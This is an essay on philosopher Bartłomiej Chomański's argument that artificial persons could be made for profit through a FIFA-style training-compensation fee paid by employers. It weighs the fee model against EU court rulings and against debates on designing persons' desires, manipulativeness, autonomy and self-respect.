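# Bartłomiej Chomański on whether artificial persons may be made for profit

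## Why is it a problem to make a person for profit?

Robot personhood is the idea that a manufactured being could one day matter morally as much as a human does. Most of the debate about it concerns which properties such a being would need. In *If robots are people, can they be made for profit?* (2021), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, the philosopher Bartłomiej Chomański supposes that companies could build persons and would want to profit from them, and he asks whether they could do so without acting reprehensibly. He argues that they could under the right institutional framework, and he sketches one that he argues is acceptable.

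Chomański is an assistant professor of philosophy at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland. He has written about emulated minds and about whether opponents of conscious machines must also oppose human procreation. In 2020 he published a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two ethicists who wanted companies to stop developing commercial machines that make moral decisions until someone gave good reasons for building them. He opposed this moratorium but set aside the possibility that people might wrong the machines, which is the subject of the 2021 article.

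### Moral persons and legal persons

"Person" has several meanings in this debate, and the problem is hard to see clearly until two of them are apart.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says people have some moral reason not to make an animal suffer, for the animal's own sake and regardless of the consequences for anyone else. A parked car has no moral status, so kicking it wrongs its owner at most. Any being with moral status is a moral patient. A moral person is a being whose moral status equals that of an ordinary adult human. In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen gives the example of the film alien E.T., who has no human DNA but is as ethically valuable as any human.

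A legal person is usually defined as anything that holds rights or duties under a legal system, or has the capacity to hold them. The legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) sets out several variants of this definition in *Legal Personhood*. Something can be a legal person without being a moral person, and vice versa. A limited company is a legal person, but it has no feelings and nobody owes it kindness for its own sake. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War were moral persons if anyone is, but Kurki recounts that they lacked the legal capacity for rights and could not, for instance, enter into an enforceable contract.

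Idaho and Utah have already created the same gap between moral and legal status for machines that nobody has built. Their statutes forbid courts and agencies to recognise an AI system as a legal person. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes these laws as a reaction to efforts to extend personhood to animals, nature and sentient machines. If a company in Boise built a moral person next year, Idaho's statute would stop the state's courts from acknowledging that person's moral status but would not change it.

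Chomański, like Petersen, uses "artificial person" to mean a manufactured being with whatever properties suffice for moral personhood. Lawyers have long used the same term for corporations. Chomański's definition doesn't require him to choose a theory of personhood. His later article, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023), lists some candidate properties, including rationality, consciousness and the capacity to take part in caring relationships, without committing to any. He assumes that engineers could one day build such a being. He does not argue that any exists, and he writes that people surely do Siri and Alexa no harm by treating them as obedient servants.

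Some philosophers reject this assumption. Steve Torrance argues that only an organic being could have the ethical properties of a person, and Petersen finds three meanings of "organic" in his argument. If it means carbon-based, Torrance himself allows that someone could in principle build a person out of custom DNA. If it means self-organising and self-maintaining, an inorganic machine could have that feature too. Petersen's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way back to the charger.

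On the third meaning, perhaps a being that gets its purpose from a designer has no purpose of its own and therefore cannot be a person. If so, no product could ever be a person, since firms design products for a purpose, and Chomański's question would not arise. Petersen objects that, by the same reasoning, humans would not be persons if it turned out that God had designed them. He adds that breeders selected Labrador retrievers to enjoy fetching, yet anyone who has spent time with one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch. Having a designer therefore does not by itself prevent a being from being a person, but it remains an open question whether the machines that engineers can actually build would want anything at all.

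### The conflict

Suppose, then, that a company can build an artificial person. The trouble comes from putting an ordinary fact about business next to an ordinary moral conviction:

1. A firm normally profits from a product by owning it and then selling it, or selling its use.
2. Nobody may own or sell a person.
3. An artificial person is a person.
4. So a firm cannot profit from an artificial person in the normal way.

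The third premise is true by definition, and few people would dispute the second. The second is a moral claim, so even if a legislature legalised the sale of artificial persons, as legislatures once legalised the sale of human beings, the sale would still be wrong. Renting them out would not help the firm much either, because the firm can keep the fee for a person's labour only if the person turns up for work, and a person whom nobody owns can refuse.

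The word "normally" in the first premise still needs explaining. Firms routinely make money from persons by employing them, but an employer does not usually pay to bring its staff into existence. The maker of an artificial person would have to recover that cost, which could be very large, from someone who is free to leave.

Löhr and Dennis (2025), in *Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots*, write that a robot's rights seem to defeat the purpose of making it, because a company could not build or sell it however it liked, or force it to work. A company that could never sell such a robot would probably never develop it, they write, or would have to operate illegally. They find the same difficulty in robot personhood, since they can hardly see how any firm could lawfully earn an income from artificial persons without a much looser concept of a person or new legislation.

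Löhr and Dennis do not cite Chomański, although his article had appeared in the same journal four years earlier, and they do not try to solve the problem as he does. Their proposal concerns "entitlements", a looser notion than moral or legal rights. An entitled robot can criticise its user and withdraw its cooperation. In one example, a man called John pushes a service robot, Jane, for fun, and Jane refuses to make him a sandwich until he apologises. Löhr and Dennis hold that a machine needs no consciousness for this, and that people would live better with chatbots that talk back. They may be right, and if so, customers have a reason to pay for a robot that can refuse them, which lessens one commercial worry about robots with rights. But the difficulty in their introduction remains for any robot that is a moral person, so a company can sell Jane with a clear conscience only if she is not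 one.

Even if nobody can profit from artificial persons, the conflict may not stop companies from building them. A company might build one without meaning to, or in the hope that no court would ever call it a person, which courts in Idaho and Utah are unlikely to do for now. The company would then have a financial reason to keep denying that it had made a person.

### Three responses

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) wants companies to avoid the problem altogether. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she explicitly excludes human beings who are owned. She has since told the podcast Imaginary Worlds, in *The Robot Uprising*, that she regrets the title because people will always associate slaves with human beings. She thinks that it is right for people to own robots and that a robot can be a servant without being a person, but that it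 would be wrong to build robots to which anyone owed personhood.

Bryson holds that builders must therefore make robots to which the owners have no ethical obligations. The manufacturer should mass-produce the body and constantly back up the robot's memory off-site, so that a house fire destroys nothing the owner cannot replace and nobody hesitates over whether to save the robot or a human. Engineers can program a robot to detect and report ill treatment, but they have no reason to make it suffer. It should not look human if they can avoid it. A firm that follows these rules can sell its robots as it would sell dishwashers, because the third premise does not apply to them.

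Bryson's reasons are mostly about humans. People have limited time and attention for social life, and she does not want them to spend it on machines. She also fears that institutions will use robots to avoid responsibility. She writes that blaming a robot for what it does on a battlefield is like blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, and excusing the chain of command.

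These are good reasons not to pretend that a tool is a person, but weaker reasons not to build a real person. Bryson presents the conclusion that nobody should build one as a corollary of her claim that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons, and refers readers to an earlier paper for a direct argument. But if a robot were a person, people would be correct to think so, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with letting them. This objection doesn't affect her engineering advice. If every builder followed that advice and knew which designs to avoid, Chomański's question would have no practical use, but it is useful as long as some company might build a person anyway, on purpose or not.

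Petersen would build the person and choose its desires. He imagines an artificial person who enjoys clean, folded laundry as humans enjoy a fine meal, and he argues that people who let it do the washing do not wrong it. Chomański argued against such servants in 2019 because their designers are too ready to steer someone else's choices. Even if Petersen is right, a servant's contentment is not enough to give its maker a business, because the servant is still a person and the ban on owning persons covers it. Petersen himself says that if the servant ever reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it continue, so a customer who had paid full price for it would have to let it go.

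Chomański's own response accepts all three premises and changes how the maker gets paid. He sets out the minimal ethical requirements that any commercial production of artificial persons would have to meet, argues that a system could meet them, then offers one possible blueprint and answers objections. A single acceptable blueprint would be enough to refute the claim that there is no morally acceptable way to make persons for profit, even if companies are unlikely to adopt that blueprint.

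Chomański's other articles on the subject show his moral reservations about making artificial persons. In the 2019 paper, he argues that building artificial servants is unethical. In the 2023 article, he grants that building them may well be immoral and argues only that criminal law should, in general, permit it, with a possible exception for extremely servile beings. He compares this to a professor who wants an intellectual heir and steers a gifted student into graduate school by keeping quiet about every other career that would suit her. The professor acts badly but should not be imprisoned for it. The article on profit concerns artificial persons who are not servants in this sense. They can take jobs and leave them, and nobody would ever own them, including the company that made them. For the maker's income, Chomański borrows an arrangement from football, in which a player's new club pays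 the clubs that trained the player.

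## How could a company earn money from persons it does not own?

Chomański deals with the ethics before the money, so his requirements come before his sketch of how the maker might get paid.

### The requirements

The artificial workers in Chomański's proposal are artificial persons whom nobody owns and whose designers do not give them a desire to cause suffering. They have a broad range of abilities, above all the ability to learn, so they can do more than the job intended for them. They can be critical of their employers and tasks, and they have a life outside work. They choose which company to work for, and they can leave it for another or stop working altogether.

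These conditions exclude the servants that Chomański criticised in 2019. He describes two kinds of servant, one that wants to do whatever humans ask and one that wants to do a particular task, like Petersen's artificial person who wants to do laundry. In both, the desire is about as strong as human hunger. A person built to crave playing the piano would therefore also be a servant, even if the career were a desirable one. An artificial worker has no such craving. Its maker presumably has to give it some wish to work, since a company would earn nothing from workers who were content to be idle. Whether giving them even this weaker wish wrongs them is a separate question.

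Human employment already meets nearly all of these conditions. A bank does not own its clerks, and they can resign and form their own opinions of its management. Recovering the maker's costs is harder.

The conditions also depend on the law, because someone who cannot sign a contract or keep their wages has no real choice of employer. Artificial workers would therefore need to be legal persons as well as moral ones. Idaho and Utah currently deny AI systems legal personhood.

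A critic could accept all of the minimal requirements and still reject the conclusion that production meeting them is permissible, because the list may be incomplete. The critic might think that makers also owe their creations lifelong support, or that nobody should choose another person's desires for gain. On either view, a company could meet every listed requirement and still wrong the persons it makes.

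### How football pays for training

Football clubs face a version of the maker's problem. A club may spend years training a teenager who then signs his first professional contract with another club. To deal with this, FIFA, the sport's world governing body, has required two payments since 2001. FIFA's *Regulations and explanatory notes* describe training compensation as a reward for clubs whose trainees turn professional, and the solidarity contribution as a payment linked to the fees clubs later pay for the same player.

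The player's new club pays the training compensation. Under FIFA's rules for moves between countries, it pays when the player first registers as a professional, and a later club pays again if he moves abroad up to the year he turns 23. FIFA sorts clubs into categories by how much they spend on training and sets a yearly cost for each category. The new club pays roughly what it would have spent to train the player itself, so the basic sum is its own category's yearly cost multiplied by the years of training. In Europe the yearly cost has long run from €10,000 in the lowest category to €90,000 in the highest, and the lowest rate applies to a player's earliest years. If a top-category club trains a player from 16 to 18 and a top-category club abroad then signs him, the second club pays the first €270,000.

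FIFA calculates these yearly costs by multiplying the cost of training one player for one year by a "player factor", the number of young players a club has to train to produce one professional. The club that signs a successful player therefore also helps to pay for training those who didn't become professionals.

The solidarity contribution depends on the player's transfer fee. When a club buys a professional out of his contract with another club, it withholds 5% of the fee and shares it among the clubs that trained him between the ages of 12 and 23. On a fee of €10 million, the contribution is €500,000, and a club that trained him for two seasons, at 16 and 17, would get €100,000 of it.

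FIFA has just rewritten its transfer rules, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. FIFA's *Bureau of the Council approves new regulatory framework* (2026) calls it the most significant reform since 2001. The new rules seem to keep both training compensation and the solidarity contribution. A law firm's summary, Withers' *The new FIFA regulations on the status and transfer of players* (2026), lists changes to the rules on breach of contract, young players' contracts and players' shares of transfer fees, but none to either payment.

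In Chomański's blueprint, the employer takes the place of the new club and the maker that of the training club. A company that hires an artificial worker pays the company that made and trained that worker. Like the player in football, the worker pays nothing. This is a possible answer to Löhr and Dennis, but it needs new legislation, because an employer has an obvious reason to hire an artificial worker without telling the maker.

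FIFA can enforce football's payments because it controls who may play. It keeps an electronic passport of each player's career and has routed the payments through a central clearing house since November 2022. Clubs still dispute them, though claims fell from 534 in the 2024/25 season to 352 in 2025/26, of which 147 were over training compensation, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*«فيفا» : مطالبات الأندية بتعويضات التدريب والتضامن تتراجع 34 %*, 2026). Ordinary labour markets have no such body, so a state would have to keep the register and collect the money.

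### An illustration in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the parts of the blueprint depend on each other. Suppose a maker spends €10 million on 100 artificial persons, or €100,000 each, and 60 of them take jobs. The other 40 do something else, as they are entitled to.

The 60 hiring fees have to cover the cost of all 100 persons. To break even, the maker must charge about €166,667 per hire (€10 million ÷ 60). To earn a 10% return, it must charge about €183,333 (€11 million ÷ 60). If an employer gains €40,000 a year from an artificial worker after paying wages, the employer recovers the higher fee in about 4.6 years.

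But the worker can quit, and the employer knows this when it decides what to pay. If a quarter of the remaining artificial workers quit at the end of each year, the average stay is four years, and an employer will pay at most 4 × €40,000 for a worker, even ignoring interest.

| Share who quit each year | Average stay | Most an employer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | €400,000 |
| 20% | 5 years | €200,000 |
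| 25% | 4 years | €160,000 |
| 40% | 2.5 years | €100,000 |

The maker gets its 10% return only if fewer than about 22% of workers quit each year. Above 24%, it cannot recover its costs. The maker can therefore profit from workers who are free to quit, but only if most of them choose to stay.

Companies would look for ways around this. An employer might require a worker who leaves early to repay part of the fee, but only workers with savings could then afford to quit. Or the employer might pay the maker in instalments, say €30,000 for each year the worker stays. That protects the employer and leaves the worker free to go. But the maker would need workers to stay just over six years on average to collect €183,333 for each, and it would lose money whenever someone resigned.

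Although the employer pays the fee, some or all of it may come out of the artificial worker's wages. Employers pay no such fee to hire humans. Spread over ten years, €183,333 is about €18,000 a year, so an employer choosing between a human and an equally good artificial worker would want to pay the artificial worker about that much less each year. A lower wage is a milder burden than a debt, because a worker who quits owes nothing. Still, artificial workers might reasonably resent paying for their own manufacture when their human colleagues do not.

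### Where would the profit come from?

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union raise doubts about the football analogy. Chomański did not test the analogy against them, and the second came three years after his article.

The first case concerned Olivier Bernard, a trainee at the French club Olympique Lyonnais. According to EUbusiness' *Football clubs eligible for compensation, EU Court rules* (2010), Lyon offered him a one-year professional contract, but he turned it down and signed with Newcastle United in England. Lyon sued him and Newcastle for €53,357.16, the salary he would have earned that year.

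In its 2010 judgment the court accepted that clubs may receive compensation for training, because they cannot know which trainees will succeed and small clubs might stop training players without some payment. The sum has to relate to the actual cost of training, but clubs may include the cost of trainees who never play professionally. Laskowski (2018), in *Solidarity compensation framework in football revisited*, explains that the French rules did not meet this requirement, since the damages Lyon could claim were unrelated to its training costs. EUbusiness reported the ruling as a win for Lyon, but the ruling favoured the club only by approving compensation in principle.

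By that standard, the maker in the illustration could charge €166,667, because the fee may cover the costs of the 40 persons who never take a job as well as the 60 who do. The other €16,667 is harder to justify because it is profit, not reimbursement. Chomański needs to justify it, since he set out to show that companies could make persons for profit.

Football clubs make money from young players largely by selling those still under contract, and the 5% solidarity contribution comes out of those transfer fees. The buying club pays a fee because the player cannot simply leave his current club. Nobody would pay such a fee for an artificial worker who can resign and start work elsewhere. So of football's two payments to training clubs, only training compensation suits a worker who is free to leave, and the court tied that payment to costs.

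This looks like a serious difficulty, though probably not a fatal one. Investors who put up €10 million expect a return, and a regulator could count a normal return as a production cost. If the regulator set a flat fee based on the industry's average costs, as FIFA does with its categories, a maker with below-average costs could keep the difference. The maker could also employ some of the artificial workers itself, if they were willing, and earn the €40,000 a year like any other employer. The court was applying EU law on the free movement of workers, which doesn't settle what is morally acceptable, and a legislature outside the EU could allow a fee that includes a profit margin.

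The court's reasoning is harder to answer. The court accepted a burden on players' freedom because the public wants to encourage the training of young footballers, but only as far as that aim required. Anyone who wants to burden artificial workers in the same way has to explain why the public should want more of them made, and letting the maker earn 10% does not seem to be a good enough reason.

### Can the worker really leave?

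The second case shows how a payment between companies can restrict the person it concerns. In 2014 the Russian club Lokomotiv Moscow cancelled the contract of the French midfielder Lassana Diarra, who had refused to train or accept a pay cut, and sought compensation from him. According to Pinsent Masons' *How FIFA's new transfer rules will shake up player trading* (2026), Diarra tried to join Charleroi in Belgium, but under FIFA's rules the club might have to share liability for what he owed. FIFA refused to exempt Charleroi and would not issue the certificate he needed, so he could not move. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later ordered him to pay Lokomotiv €10 million.

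In October 2024 the EU court found that several of these rules broke EU law on free movement and competition. The case was about breach of contract, not training compensation, and an artificial worker who resigns has breached nothing. But it is relevant to any system that charges the next employer, because the possibility of a bill helped keep Charleroi from hiring Diarra even though nobody had forbidden the club to do so.

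A hiring fee of €183,333 could have a similar effect on artificial workers. A hospital chain might be able to pay it, but a village school probably could not, so workers could choose only among employers with capital. The fee would also make part-time work harder to get. A worker who went half-time to have more of a life outside work might bring the employer €20,000 a year instead of €40,000. The employer would then need more than nine years to recover the fee, and few would take the risk that the worker might quit before then.

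This matters less if only the first employer pays the fee, because the worker can then change jobs without anyone paying again. Charging every new employer would make each move harder. Laskowski infers from the court's rulings that compensation should shrink over time and with each transfer, and a fee for artificial workers could shrink in the same way. A state could go further and charge a general levy on companies that employ artificial workers, then give the money to the makers. No particular worker would then have a price, although the makers would have to agree on how to divide the money.

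Even after the reform, football would be a poor guide to the right to quit. Under the 2027 rules, Withers explains, a national association can no longer block a player's registration because of a contract dispute. A new club shares liability only if it induced the breach, though the rules presume that it did if it signs the player within 45 days. But contracts still bind players. A player who signs before turning 23 enters a protected period of up to four seasons, and if he breaks the contract in that time, he can face a ban of four to six months from official matches. Another law firm's client alert, Kaufman & Canoles' *FIFA’s 2027 Transfer System Overhaul* (2026), warns clubs not to mistake the reform for a free-exit labour market. Chomański needs something much closer to free exit, so he can use football's training payments as a model, but not its contracts.

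One of the new rules would be worth borrowing. From 2027, when a player earning less than €150,000 a year makes a permanent international transfer for a fee, the club that releases him must generally give him 5% of the fixed part of the fee. A similar rule in the illustration would give each artificial worker about €9,200 of the hiring fee. This would not remove the pressure on wages, but the worker would start life with some savings, which would make it easier to refuse a bad job.

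### The ones who do not work

A football club trains a boy who already has parents, a home and usually a school, and he goes back to them if the club drops him at 17. A maker of artificial persons brings them into existence. Its fee pays for their creation as well as their training, whereas football clubs have never paid a player's mother for giving birth to him.

Charging money to create persons is not obviously wrong. Fertility clinics charge for helping to create children they do not own, and most people do not object. But a clinic's customers are the future parents, who intend to raise the child whatever career it chooses. In Chomański's arrangement the customer is an employer, which pays only for those who come to work. Nobody has paid for the other 40 in the illustration or promised to look after them.

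The 40 would still need electricity, repairs and somewhere to be, and perhaps computing time if they are software. If this costs €15,000 a year for each of them, supporting them all for ten years would cost €6 million. To recover that as well as its other costs and its 10% return, the maker would have to raise the fee from €183,333 to about €283,333, which an employer would need just over seven years to earn back. Employers would then pay the fee only if fewer than about 14% of workers quit each year.

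The state could instead support the artificial persons who decline to work, as many states support unemployed humans. The maker would then keep what it earned from the others, while taxpayers paid for those who brought it no income. That seems unfair to the taxpayers, since the maker knew from the start that some of its creations would decline to work and went ahead because it expected to profit from the rest. Parents who had children on the same reasoning would still have a duty to feed the ones who earned them nothing.

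If nobody supports artificial persons, they must work or go without power, so a right to stop working means little to them. Many humans are in much the same position, but no company put them there to make money. The blueprint therefore needs some guarantee of support, and the maker is the most natural party to pay for it, at least at first. The maker would then have a strong financial reason to reduce the number of persons who do not work, and the cheapest way to do so might be to build persons who want to work more.

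## Does designing a person to want to work wrong that person?

Designing persons to be keener on work is wrong only if there is something wrong with choosing another person's desires. Philosophers have mostly argued about this in the case of servants, whose strongest desires are chosen by their makers.

### Walker and Petersen on servants

The philosopher Mark Walker raised the objection in 2006 with an imaginary product, the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after one particular family's children. Once activated, it hurries to the family's house and begs to start. Walker thinks that its makers have created a happy slave and robbed it of its autonomy, by which he means the ability to choose its own life plan and carry it out.

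Petersen denies that they have wronged the nanny. He imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build a person with almost any innate desires, and asks which of its buttons it would be wrong to press. Suppose that natural selection eventually produces humans with a far stronger innate love of art or science than people have today. It would be odd to call those humans less free. But the Person-o-Matic could build an exact molecular copy of one of them now. Petersen finds it hard to accept that the evolved human would be autonomous and the copy would not, when they differ only in how they came into existence. He adds that if a built-in love of sculpture leaves a person free, so must an equally strong love of childcare or laundry.

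Another complaint is that a servant will lead a less fulfilling life than it could have had. Petersen replies that if the builder had made a sculptor instead of a launderer, the sculptor would have been a different person, and the launderer would never have existed. So creating the launderer does not seem to have harmed it, as long as its life is worth living. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem.

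The problem is that the same reasoning excuses too much. Petersen's example is the miller's daughter who promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would not have married the king or had that child, so the promise apparently harms nobody. Petersen therefore allows that building a launderer instead of a sculptor may be worse, because the world then contains less well-being. But someone who builds both only adds another worthwhile life, and Petersen can find no good reason to forbid that. He still feels there is something "ethically fishy" about it, though he doesn't put much weight on the feeling.

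The IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, summarizes Chomański's argument as starting from the premise that satisfying a person's deepest desires is not wrong, other things being equal. That is plausible for a person who already has the desires, but it doesn't settle whether someone else may choose those desires for the person.

### The fault in the designer

In 2019 Chomański granted Petersen a great deal and still concluded that nobody should build artificial servants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

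1. On some plausible accounts of autonomy, an artificial servant could be autonomous, provided that it can reflect on its desires and possibly change them.
2. In some possible scenarios, building servants does more good than harm.
3. But anyone who builds one sets out to make it extremely hard for the servant to live in any other way.
4. Setting out to control another person's choices to that extent is manipulative, and manipulativeness is a vice.
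5. So it is wrong to build artificial servants.

Chomański takes his account of manipulativeness from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who treats it as a vice in Aristotle's sense. A manipulative person misjudges how far to steer others, by what means and to what ends, and is too ready to arrange things so that they do what he wants. Someone can have this vice without succeeding in manipulating anyone. A mother who secretly sabotages her adult son's job applications to keep him in town is manipulative even if he had already decided to stay. Chomański argues that the programmers of a servant are similarly at fault, whether or not they manipulate anyone, because they reduce its choice of career to more or less one option and ignore its capacity to respond to reasons.

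This gets around the nonidentity problem, because a designer can have a bad attitude without leaving the servant worse off. But it makes it harder to say how much steering is too much, because Chomański cannot point to any harm to a servant who is autonomous and no worse off. He seems to need the further claim that designers owe a future person some room to choose, even if that person would be just as happy without it. That claim is reasonable, but it is close to the claim that the designer wrongs the servant, which Petersen denies.

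Chomański admits that he has no exact threshold for when designing an AI this way becomes manipulative. He considers AIs that would choose the servile life in only 80 cases out of 100, or 60, or 51. He thinks building the 80% version would still be manipulative, but that any precise line may be arbitrary.

### Do artificial workers escape the charge?

The philosopher Maciej Musiał accepts that giving artificial persons a milder wish to work makes their maker less manipulative, but he doesn't think that weakening the wish further would solve the problem. The maker still needs them to want jobs if it is to collect its fee. It would still be deciding for its own ends what another person will want, without any regard for that person's ability to reason.

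Parents also shape what their children want, but Musiał argues that they can do so by explaining and persuading, which respects a child's reason. A designer cannot persuade someone who does not exist yet. Musiał considers parents who only force and order their children about manipulative too.

The contrast between designers and parents is less sharp than Musiał needs. Parents who want a baby to love music sing to it rather than give it reasons. And as Chomański points out in his 2023 article, a designer does not override any values, because an artificial person has none before being programmed. That doesn't fully excuse the designer, since people can disregard those who do not exist yet. An architect who leaves the ramps out of a new school, for example, disregards future pupils in wheelchairs. A better contrast is that parents can notice that a child hates the piano and stop the lessons,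 whereas a designer decides what the person will want before the person can object.

Chomański denies that this difference in speed matters. He imagines someone instilling 1% of the values each month, then each week, then each day. No single increase in speed seems to change the moral verdict, so he concludes that instilling them all at once is no worse. This reasoning is not safe, because it would also imply that drinking a bottle of whisky in a minute is no worse than drinking it over a month.

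Musiał also describes how designers could avoid manipulativeness altogether. They could give an artificial person no innate desires, or let an algorithm choose them at random, and make sure the person could later reconsider them. The person would then be as unpredictable as any human. Strictly, the designers could not even stop the algorithm from choosing a desire to make others suffer, because excluding that desire would also steer the person. Musiał does not insist on this. Following Baron, he holds that manipulativeness is always objectionable but can be justified, particularly when it prevents serious harm.

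Preventing cruelty is a good justification for designing a wish to work, but profit looks like a poor one. A maker may also not need to design that wish at all. In the invented figures above, 60 of 100 artificial persons took jobs. If random desires left only 10 willing to, the maker would have to charge €1 million per hire to break even, more than any employer in the illustration would pay. But most humans work because they want things that cost money, and an artificial person would at least need electricity. The maker could therefore design the skills and rely on wages to motivate them, provided it did not also give them expensive tastes.

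The conclusions of Chomański's two articles are consistent, since he condemns artificial servants in 2019 and excludes them from the business in 2021. His reasons are harder to reconcile. In 2019 he held that designers can be manipulative even without complete control over an AI's psychology, and this could include the makers of artificial workers, who have partial control. He can hold both positions if he says that giving workers a mild wish to work, among many other desires, does not steer them excessively. That is defensible, because parents who bring up a child to earn a living one day are not manipulative.

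But the defence works only while the wish to work stays mild, and the maker earns more as the wish gets stronger, because employers will pay more for workers who rarely quit. A maker that kept strengthening the wish would eventually be building servants, and Chomański admits that he cannot say exactly how strong the wish would have to be for that to happen.

### Autonomy and self-respect

Chomański may also have conceded too much about autonomy. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude*, a working paper that *The Philosophical Quarterly* later accepted, that making an AI a willing servant impairs its autonomy even if it is happy and free to leave. He considers servants with no desires unrelated to their service. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband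 prefers but, unlike the servant, still has some desires of her own. Bales thinks that someone whose every aim depends on another's wishes is hardly self-governing and lacks self-respect.

He also thinks that autonomy depends partly on a person's history, a claim Petersen meant his example of a molecular copy to disprove. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, until a dean hypnotises Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. The two now want much the same things, but only Ann seems autonomous. This doesn't settle the dispute about servants, because Petersen could reply that the dean overrode desires Beth already had, while a new servant has none to override.

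Bales argues more directly that people's autonomy suffers if they have their desires because those desires serve their creator's interests. This seems to apply to artificial workers, since the maker's reason for giving them a wish to work is to earn a fee. But Bales suspects that choosing a being's desires in advance need not impair its autonomy if the designer aims at the being's flourishing and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. A maker could aim at both flourishing and profit, though outsiders would find it hard to tell which aim had decided a particular design.

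Bales also answers the nonidentity problem by rejecting the principle that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. For example, a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom may act wrongly even if she ends up no worse off. The wife already exists, so Bales adds a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child might be better off alive than never born, but the couple plainly act wrongly, and Bales thinks they wrong the child. If so, an act can wrong the person it creates. A mild wish to work is nothing like slavery, but makers cannot rule out having wronged a person just because that person owes them their existence.

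Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that artificial persons must be designed to have self-respect. Chomański quotes one of their cases, a servant that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile, or die to spare the owner a 1% chance of death. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its creators for building someone who cannot see that its life matters as much as the owner's.

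Paid work need not involve a lack of self-respect. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes a man called Cam, who has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s. Cam likes the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could choose a similar life without lacking self-respect, but that it would quit if conditions became bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. The artificial workers in Chomański's blueprint could be like this.

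Schwitzgebel also thinks that artificial persons should have a long developmental period, as human children do, in which to explore their values before they commit to a career. At the €15,000 a year assumed earlier for upkeep, ten years of this would cost the maker €150,000 per person, more than the €100,000 spent on making each one.

### Should it be a crime?

Chomański defends his 2023 view that making servants should generally be legal by comparing the design of a servant to a similar private wrong, in which a professor steers a student into graduate school. He imagines that another private person, Clancy, finds out, kidnaps the professor and locks him in a utility closet. This punishment is obviously excessive. Since criminal punishment also relies on force, Chomański concludes that the state should not punish the professor or the designer of a servant either.

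He then makes the case more like programming. A violent response might seem justified if the professor had slipped a mind-control pill into the student's water, but the pill would override values the student already has, whereas a designer has no existing values to override. Chomański thinks a better comparison is a first-year student with no career preferences, in whom the professor gradually instils a love of philosophy and a high tolerance for turgid prose. Kidnapping the professor for this would be excessive too.

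In another case, Old McDonald and his wife Wendy conceive a son, Ronald, only so that he can help on the farm and eventually inherit it. They raise him to be an obedient farmworker, though they would grudgingly let him leave. In one version, they give him genes that make him likely to obey and to enjoy farm work. Their neighbour Denny kidnaps Ronald to find him better parents, or locks the McDonalds in her barn for a year. Chomański argues that Denny goes too far even if the McDonalds have denied Ronald's moral status. He uses the case against the view that the law may punish people for such a denial even when they harm nobody.

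He gives a similar answer to the objection that designers violate a right to an open future, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg ascribed to children. Children also have a right to free expression, but nobody expects the state to punish parents who tell them to be quiet and do their homework. Besides, Feinberg's defence of the right relies on a child's inborn temperament, which gives the child some part in its own upbringing, whereas an artificial person may have only the temperament its designer chose.

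The kidnapping comparison would also count against punishments that most people accept. Suppose Clancy discovers that his neighbour has evaded a fortune in tax and locks him in the closet for a year. That is outrageous too, yet most people think a court may imprison a serious tax evader. Clancy, unlike a court, has no authority to punish anyone, and he has not held a trial. Chomański replies that kidnapping the professor would look excessive even if Clancy were a police chief. That seems right, but only because it is already clear that nobody should go to prison for bad career advice, so the comparison adds little. It will mainly persuade readers who think the state has no more right to use force than a private person does. The *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, where the article appeared, may have many such readers.

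Families also differ from companies, because two reasons for not interfering with parents don't apply to a firm that builds servants by the thousand. The first is that raising children gives many people's lives meaning. Bales thinks humans therefore have a broad right to have children, but that there is plausibly no such right to create AIs. The second is that taking Ronald from his parents might hurt him.

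Chomański allows that extreme servility, as in Schwitzgebel and Garza's cases, may be an exception. But he doubts that any law could draw the line well. If it is a crime to build a butler that would die to save its owner from a 1% loss of welfare, he asks, what about 10%, or 50%? He suggests a deliberately vague ban on building persons with "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which each community could interpret in its own way, perhaps through its courts. But a company could then build its butlers in the most lenient community.

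Most penalties for companies are milder than prison, and Chomański considers one of them, the loss of a licence. In his example, Clancy forbids the professor to advise students and kidnaps him only when he disobeys. Chomański thinks that this is still excessive, so a licence that the state can revoke is no better than a criminal ban. But the same reasoning would rule out fines, and nearly all other regulation, since the state eventually uses force against people who refuse to pay or comply. A €50 fine for dropping litter is not an absurd punishment, as prison would be, even though a court can act against someone who defies the fine for years, because the harsher penalty is for the defiance.

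Chomański accepts non-violent remedies. Critics can write books, neighbours can refuse to deal with wrongdoers, and the state can withdraw its support. Withdrawing state support would be powerful against the makers in his blueprint, because they depend on the state to collect their fees from employers. The state could refuse to collect fees for any maker that builds servants, and it could inspect the designs of a maker whose workers rarely quit. Makers would then lose their main reason for building persons who cannot bring themselves to leave, and the state would not need to imprison anyone.

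## Does the argument apply to the AI systems sold today?

Chomański's argument is about makers who know they have built a person. A company that sells AI today doesn't know whether its product is a person. It probably isn't, but philosophers disagree about what would make it one.

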